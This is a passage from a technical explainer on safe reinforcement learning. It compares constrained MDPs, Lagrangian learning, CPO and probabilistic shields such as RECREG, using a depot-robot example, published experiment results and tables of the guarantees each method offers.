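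3. Among the changes that keep the new policy close to the old one, choose the one with the highest predicted reward for which the predicted safety cost is within the limit.
4. Shrink the change if the recorded data suggest that it would break the limit after all.
5. If no small change can meet the limit, make one that only reduces the safety cost.

CPO also uses a price for the safety cost, but it calculates a new one at each update instead of adjusting the old one.

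The predictions are reliable only for policies similar to the current one. Achiam and colleagues measure similarity by an average divergence between the two policies' choices, which may not exceed δ. If the current policy is π and the exact update gives π′, they prove that

J_C(π′) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) ρ ε / (1 − ρ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future safety cost. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it allows the safety cost to exceed the limit by 14. If the only safety cost is 1 for a single fatal fall, no policy could do that badly, so the bound gives no protection. The practical version also relies on further approximations and on estimates from samples.

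CPO performed much better than the bound requires. Achiam and colleagues tested it on simulated robots that ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs, with 5 or 10 repetitions per task. CPO brought the average safety cost almost directly to the limit and kept it there. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually but often overshot it first, for example when the four-legged robot suddenly learned to run. Starting with a very high penalty prevented this in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

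### Why an average permits individual failures

The 40/60 policy meets its limit exactly, and about 20 of 1,000 runs end in a fall. These falls don't violate the specification, because the limit on J_C applies to the policy as a whole. All of the risk is in the 400 runs that use the ledge, where the robot has a 5% chance of falling.

If the limit is exactly zero, however, and safety costs are never negative, runs with a positive safety cost must have probability zero. Any run that enters the pit does so after finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so a plan that allows such a run has an average safety cost above zero. The linear program with *d* = 0 therefore gives "corridor, walk", the same answer as a search for a plan that is certain to avoid the pit. If safety costs could be negative, this might not hold, because negative costs in some runs could offset harm in others.

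The argument holds only for an exact solution. A learning agent that aims for zero violations still has to discover which actions cause harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a Lagrangian method to cross a grid map without hitting pedestrians or entering a military zone. With the limit set to zero, the agents broke these rules between 206 and 817 times on average over 500,000 steps, depending on how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changed. The agents that averaged 206 violations did not learn to reach the goal.

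### Stricter limits

A probability limit caps the chance that a run contains any failure. In the depot this is the same as the average limit, because a run contains at most one fall. The two limits differ when harm can accumulate within a run. A policy that causes ten scratches in 1% of runs has the same average as one that causes a single scratch in 10% of runs, but it is only a tenth as likely to cause any scratch in a given run.

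A limit on tail risk restricts the average harm in the worst runs, for example the worst 5%. If the robot falls in 2% of runs, the worst 5% contain all the falls and average 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 falls each. Limiting this average to 0.1 lowers the permitted probability of a fall to 0.005. Achiam and colleagues cite a similar method, by Chow and colleagues, that limits percentiles of the cost. A plain percentile limit can miss the danger, because a requirement that 95% of runs be free of falls permits a 2% failure rate however severe the falls are.

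Some shields set a still stricter limit, on the risk of the action taken in each state. A limit of 0.02 always rules out "cross". If the limit applied to the state's risk before the agent chose an action, the robot could satisfy it by tossing another coin on the ledge.

The limits lead to these best policies in the depot:

| Condition | Runs that take the ledge | Average action cost | Expected falls in 1,000 runs |
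|---|---|---|---|
| no safety condition | 100% | 2 | 50 |
| average safety cost, or probability of a fall, at most 0.02 | 40% | 4.4 | 20 |
| average of at most 0.1 falls in the worst 5% of runs | 10% | 5.6 | 5 |
| risk of every action at most 0.02 | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| no fall in any run | 0% | 6 | 0 |

Goodall and Belardinelli's method, RECREG, uses a shield to limit the probability of failure to ε. The agent learns one policy for the task and a backup policy that only avoids failure. At step *t*, the shield permits the task policy's action if the risk of failure from taking it and then following the backup policy is below a budget ε_t. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The budgets ε₀, ε₁, … must add up to no more than ε. If the backup policy has some risk of its own, that risk uses up part of ε, so the budgets have to leave room for it.

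With ε = 0.02, RECREG would always block "cross" because its risk exceeds even the whole risk budget. The robot would take the corridor at a cost of 6, although a policy with a cost of 4.4 also meets the limit. The shield checks the risk of each action in the state where the robot would take it, whereas the CMDP solution averages risk over the coin toss at the depot.

### The guarantees side by side

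| Approach | What it promises | When the promise holds | What someone must know beforehand | Does it guarantee the goal? | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved plan or policy | no failure in any run | execution | every possible outcome, the fail states and the goal | yes, if the proof covers the goal | checking one plan: with its length; finding one: exponentially with the number of facts, in the worst case |
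| Zero-risk shield | no failure in any run | training and execution, while the shield is active | every possible outcome that affects safety, and the fail states | no | about linearly with the transitions in the safety model, whose states can grow exponentially with the number of facts |
| Shield with a limit on total risk | a maximum probability of failure | training and execution, once the risk estimates are reliable | probabilities, or data from which to estimate them | no | with the size of the safety model and the data needed |
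| CMDP solved exactly | a maximum average safety cost | execution | all probabilities, rewards and safety costs | no, unless a constraint requires it | one unknown for each action in each state |
| Lagrangian learning | a maximum average safety cost | after convergence | a way to measure the safety cost during runs | no | mainly with the training needed; no list of states |
| CPO | a maximum average safety cost, plus an error term | after each exact update; approximately in practice | as for Lagrangian learning, and a starting policy within the limit | no | mainly with the training needed; no list of states |

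The guarantees in the first four rows depend on the model's accuracy, and any of them can fail if the model omits a possible outcome. Constrained learning does not use a model, but it relies on estimates from past runs, which can miss dangers that did not occur in those runs.

Methods that learn the risks during training also need time before any guarantee applies. When RECREG estimates probabilities from experience, its guarantee holds only after the agent has tried every action in every state a minimum number of times, and some of those trials may be fatal. That minimum grows with the number of states, and halving the permitted error quadruples it.

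According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, an exact technique for machines with continuous states, becomes infeasible beyond about four dimensions. Techniques that enclose the reachable states in simple shapes usually need only polynomial time, but cannot handle every shape of safe region. Building a safety model also takes people's time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* attributes the limited use of shields to the formal-methods expertise and engineering effort they require, and offers a software library to reduce both.

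### Experiments that compare the approaches

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of enforcing safety on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. The first replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the second moves it to the nearest safe action, and the third lets the agent choose only from safe actions. The comparison used five learning algorithms with ten repetitions each. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while unprotected agents still committed some after training had converged. Replacement gave the highest average reward of the three. With a small penalty for each replacement, the agent outperformed the average unprotected agent.

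The safe agents did not have to give up reward to stay safe here, because stabilising a quadrotor and keeping it within safe bounds require similar behaviour. The unprotected agents used ordinary reinforcement learning, so the experiment gives no evidence about CMDP methods. The lack of violations was expected, because the simulator drew its disturbances from the same set that the safety calculation allowed for.

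Ascari and colleagues compared a shield with a Lagrangian method. In their experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses one of four directions and travels to the next intersection. The shield learns how likely each journey is to finish without a violation. It makes the agent less likely to choose risky journeys but does not forbid them. The researchers ran each method ten times on each of two maps, with 500,000 steps per run. One map is large and requires a long detour. The other is smaller, but with probability 0.3 the agent repeats its previous move instead of making a new one.

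When the shield learned its risk estimates during training, it had 83% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method on the large map and 80% fewer on the smaller one. Both methods learned to reach the goal. When the shield learned the estimates in advance, violations fell to nearly zero on the large map and by 99% on the smaller one. A shield that looked only one step ahead did worse. On the smaller map, the new shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when it learned its estimates during training.

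These reductions are large, but they are not guarantees. The chosen Lagrangian settings led to about 770 violations in the tuning runs for the large map, and an 83% reduction would still leave about 130.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with CPO, two Lagrangian methods and several others on small tasks such as grid worlds and Pac-Man, with ten repetitions. RECREG reached the required probability of safety in almost all of them. The other methods were less consistent, and those that met the requirement often earned less reward. On the video game Seaquest, with five repetitions, RECREG earned more than a Lagrangian method while keeping violations low. An unconstrained agent also had few violations of one of the two Seaquest safety rules, because that rule mostly describes good play.

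They also compared RECREG with another shield, ProbShield, which divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. Both received the exact model, so neither had an advantage in information:

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety, reward | ProbShield: safety, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
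| Coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward in all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the requirement once, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error. ProbShield can in principle find the best policy within the limit, but it gives the agent many more choices to learn about, which outweighed that advantage in these experiments.

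### Unequal information

The comparisons between shields and constrained learning do not isolate the effect of the method. Ascari and colleagues' shield received the safety rules and error-free sensor readings for the four neighbouring cells, so it could identify a pedestrian as a danger before the agent hit one. The Lagrangian agent received only a safety cost of 1 after each violation, so it could learn a rule only by breaking it. The 83% reduction therefore combines the benefits of shielding and of knowing the rules. A fairer test would give the Lagrangian agent the shield's risk estimates as an additional safety cost.

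Results that use estimates learned in advance are even harder to compare, because collecting the data for those estimates may involve violations. The version that learns its estimates during training counts any such violations in its total.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. Its shield starts with a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can keep the system safe. The baselines, CPO and a Lagrangian method, have neither, and the paper calls the comparison "not directly fair". The shield allowed some violations early in training but none once its model was accurate. At the end of training, the learned policy was still unsafe without the shield, whereas a CMDP method is meant to produce a policy that is safe on its own.

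Constrained learning methods also differ in how they trade safety against reward. *ProSh* (2025) compares a probabilistic shield with five of them on six tasks. In most cases, PPO-Saute was the only one of the five that was safe during training, while others allowed more risk in exchange for more reward. A comparison with a single Lagrangian method therefore does not show how shields compare with constrained learning in general.

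### When an average is enough

Sometimes every useful plan carries some risk. Suppose builders close the depot's corridor, so the robot can reach G only by the ledge. A zero-risk condition then rules out every delivery attempt. A limit of 0.05 lets the robot deliver in 95% of runs and makes explicit how much risk someone has accepted for those deliveries.

Developers who seek absolute guarantees often narrow the definition of failure. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal safety", under which a collision that another road user makes inevitable does not count against the vehicle. Even a complete proof of legal safety can leave passengers exposed to other drivers' mistakes. An average limit can at least include those collisions in the total.

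Constraints on averages also suit minor harm that adds up, such as wear on a robot's wheels. When unsafe actions cause no major damage, Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for methods without formal guarantees, particularly because these methods need no model.

The case for CMDPs is much weaker when harm is rare and severe. Goodall and Belardinelli consider CMDPs often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because they enforce safety only in expectation. Krasowski and colleagues argue that hard guarantees are needed during both training and use when failures would be disastrous. Suppose a scratch has a safety cost of 1 and a death has a safety cost of 1,000. A limit of 1 on the expected cost per run then permits a scratch in every run or a death in one run in a thousand. Raising the cost of a death makes the permitted deaths rarer but still permits some.

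Learning from samples, like random testing, can also miss rare accidents, because one that happens once in a million runs hardly ever appears in the data. The Lagrangian method then estimates the expected harm as zero and lowers the penalty for it, whatever the true risk is. Confirming with 95% confidence that the accident rate is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without an accident.

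A system can use different conditions for different harms. A shield could keep the depot robot out of the pit in every run, while a CMDP limits its average wear. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* instead applies both methods to the same condition. It trains the controller with a Lagrangian penalty for breaking the condition, then, during use, corrects any action that would still break it.
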